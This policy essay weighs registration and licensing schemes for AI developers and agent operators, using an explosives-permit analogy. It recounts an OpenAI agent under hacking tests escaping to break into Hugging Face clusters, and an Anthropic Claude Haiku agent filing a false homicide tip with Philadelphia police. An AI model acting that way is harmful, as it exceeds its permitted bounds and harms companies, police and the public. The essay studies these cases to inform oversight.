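The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to register themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and some police work. Each entry gives the provider's name, address and contact details, and the public will be able to read most entries. A job applicant rejected by an AI system could use the database to find the company behind it. The Act classifies systems by their purpose, so most agents that book hotels or write code need no entry, however capable they are. The registration requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone it to December 2, 2027.

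The Act treats large general-purpose models separately. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ operations. The Commission must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. These rules are fairly close to the 2023 proposal, though the list is public and a developer doesn't need permission to release its model.

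Hadfield notes that China registers algorithms and chatbots, and that the United States had no register specifically for AI when she wrote. An executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 required developers to tell the US government when they were training a model above a certain size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

New York will have something like a register from January 1, 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. The largest developers will have to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, giving their address, main owners and a contact, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.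 It defines incidents in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip to the police would almost certainly not count. Neither law covers a company that only runs agents on another developer's model.

Federal law requires no license to release a model. Developers let CAISI test their models voluntarily and, as Third Way notes, can withdraw at any time. The government can still stop a model by other means. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a weakness in the model's safeguards and told officials. According to Third Way, those officials had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations, and the government had not determined that Fable was riskier than other models. The directive had much the same effect as revoking a license, but Anthropic had no standard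 it could have tried to meet beforehand.

A bill that Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would be closer to true licensing. It would bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill is pending, as is Senator Warner's, which would register the providers of some agents but would not require a license to build or run a dangerous one.

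### An explosives permit for 500 agents

Suppose a company in St. Louis runs 500 agents that order and pay for supplies for university laboratories, including chemicals and synthetic DNA. Under a law modeled on the federal explosives permit, the company would apply for a license in its own name. It would list its owner, its chief executive and the head of its agent team as responsible persons, and each would submit fingerprints. Twelve of its 80 employees can start an agent, raise its spending limit or copy its keys, so the authority would check those 12 but not, for example, the receptionist. The explosives law's list of barred people would need some changes, since a conviction for computer fraud is more relevant here than a dishonorable discharge.

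The company would also keep an access log. If 500 agents were running in the morning and the staff started 40 and shut down 25, the log should show 515 that evening. The log could easily include who started each agent and with which permissions, which a quarry's log can leave out. If a DNA manufacturer received a suspicious order from one of the 500 agents, the company should be able to use the log to trace it to one of the 12 employees, or at least to that employee's login.

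The next morning, the company's cloud bill shows 517 agents running instead of 515. The company now has 24 hours to report the two it can't explain.

| Explosives rule | Version for the 500 agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed company | License in the operator's name | Yes |
| Named officers | People who direct how the company uses agents | Yes |
| Cleared employees | Staff who can start agents, change their permissions or copy their keys | Mostly, but a cloud provider's staff may have similar access |
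| Daily log | Agents started and stopped, by whom and with which permissions | Yes, in more detail than at a quarry |
| Count of the stock | Number of agents running | No, because a thief can copy an agent and leave the original |
| Report of a loss within 24 hours | Report of an unexplained agent or a stolen key | Partly, because agents work so quickly |
| Supplier checks the permit | Developer, bank or DNA manufacturer checks the license | Not by the developer if the model is open-weight |

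Counting agents does not reliably reveal theft, because a thief who copies two of them leaves all 515 running, whereas stolen cartridges leave a gap in the stock. The company in St. Louis noticed the two extra agents only because they were running on its own cloud account. It would do better to control the keys that agents need to access its bank account and suppliers. If each key expires after an hour and only the company can renew it, a stolen copy will soon lose that access, though the thief can still use the copy for something else.

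The 24-hour reporting limit is too long for a serious attack. The programmer Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's agents had administrator control of several Hugging Face clusters in under 13 hours. A law could require a report within an hour, but companies would then report many false alarms.

If the St. Louis company rents its model, the developer can ask to see the license before opening an account and can cut the company off if it loses the license. If the company downloads an open-weight model, no supplier checks its license, and the company still has a working copy if the license is revoked. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model for its own use should have to check the model's registration. She thought the question could wait because open-weight models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 and did not count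 as frontier models. That reason is out of date. When Hugging Face analyzed the attack on its systems, it used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, for work it had first tried to give to leading commercial models.

A license for a permission would still have some effect, because a DNA manufacturer or a bank can turn away an unlicensed customer regardless of which model made the request.

### How OpenAI's agents were traced

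OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion by connecting several alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's own AI agents worked through in hours rather than the days people would usually have needed. The agents also listed the credentials the intruder had touched.

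None of this identified the intruder. When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, it had informed the police and knew autonomous agents were involved, but it did not know whose they were or which model they ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. Willison's timeline gives the next steps. On July 19, OpenAI connected suspicious activity in its research systems with its tests of hacking ability and started canceling the credentials involved. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21, 12 days after the attack began and five days after Hugging Face made it public.

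OpenAI said in its statement that its security team discovered the activity internally. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. Both can be true, because OpenAI could have noticed something odd in its own systems without knowing where else the agents had been. The two companies made the connection when they found the same stolen credentials in their records.

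A registration plate would not have helped identify OpenAI any sooner, because agents that break into a system don't have to show one. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used four accounts on other services, so tracing the traffic and subpoenaing one of those services might have identified an innocent customer, much as tracing a stolen gun can lead to the burglary victim who owned it.

A permit might have saved two or three days, because the licensing office would have had a list of companies that test highly capable agents on hacking tasks. Once Hugging Face reported the breach, an official could have called each company and asked what it had been running since July 9. OpenAI might then have searched its systems on July 16 or 17 instead of at the weekend. The duty to report within 24 hours would have made little difference, since OpenAI found the problem on July 19 and had worked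 out the connection by the next day.

This assumes that the list is short and that the license covers a company's internal tests. The agents ran partly on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a license required only for public release would not have covered it.

Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one. The state accuses the company of testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety.

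### How police learned who sent the false tip

On July 18, the weekend OpenAI began finding signs of its escaped agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to a detective.

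The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, compares the published accounts. The police statement also mentions September 28, apparently the date Anthropic discovered the tip. If so, Anthropic took 72 days to notice what its model had done and nine more to tell the police.

A plate could have been much faster here. If the agent had sent an identifier with the form, the police would have had a number leading to Anthropic on July 18. They would still have needed a reason to look it up, and a message in a spam folder might not have given them one. The identifier would have been most useful if the website's software had automatically notified the operator when it marked the agent's message as spam. A register would make that possible without any work by the police.

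The police might also have traced the sender's internet address to Anthropic, but they had no reason to try. A permit with a 24-hour reporting rule would have cut the nine days to one. It would not have shortened the other 72 days unless the authority had also required Anthropic to review its test records more often.

Many licensing schemes for high-capability agents would not have covered the Claude Haiku agent that sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so a threshold based on compute or tested capability might well have left it out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A legislature would be unlikely to require a license for filling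 in a public form. A company license covering everything Anthropic runs would have applied.

### Cost, large firms and operators who ignore the rule

Licensing could be expensive. If 100,000 companies needed a license to run agents, and the authority inspected them as often as ATF inspects explosives businesses, it would have to carry out about 37,000 inspections a year. ATF carries out about 3,300 explosives inspections a year. Hadfield argues that disclosure shouldn't be a major burden, because a well-run developer already keeps track of its models' size, training data and test results. That is convincing for a register of a few dozen developers, but much less so for a license that every operator must have. It would be better to license very few operators. A law limited to dangerous permissions could build on the checks that banks and many DNA manufacturers already make, and would not require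 a license for booking agents.

A fixed cost also hurts a start-up more than it hurts Google. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach spares small developers by regulating only large ones. Exempting small operators is harder to justify, because a company with five employees can run a dangerous agent. A cheap license for them may not solve the problem either, since hardly anyone wants the cheap explosives permit. Small businesses would probably rent agents from a licensed provider instead. An injured person would then have an established company to approach, but legislators would have to decide whether that was worth giving large providers more customers.

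Large firms may also have better connections. Third Way complains that the present system is opaque and makes decisions about models appear to depend on relationships with officials. Compulsory vetting, which it favors, would at least apply the same tests to everyone. A licensing office could still favor some applicants, so applicants would need written reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal.

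Criminals will not apply for a license. In their 2023 proposal, Hadfield and colleagues accepted that most of those who complied would be harmless, but argued that registration would help reveal companies and people who were trying to avoid it. That may work against a company that sells an unregistered model, because it has to advertise, but it won't expose someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Foreign operators pose the same problem here as they do for the scholars' registers, because only those who want local customers have a reason to comply.

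A rule that only law-abiding companies follow would still have covered both incidents in July, because OpenAI and Anthropic are well-known companies that would presumably have applied for a license if the law had required one. But in their August article, Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could cover its tracks and be harder to trace than OpenAI was. If that operator needs a bank transfer or a shipment of DNA, whoever handles the request can ask to see a license. If it only wants to break into a server, the police will have to work from the server's logs and hope the operator has made a mistake.
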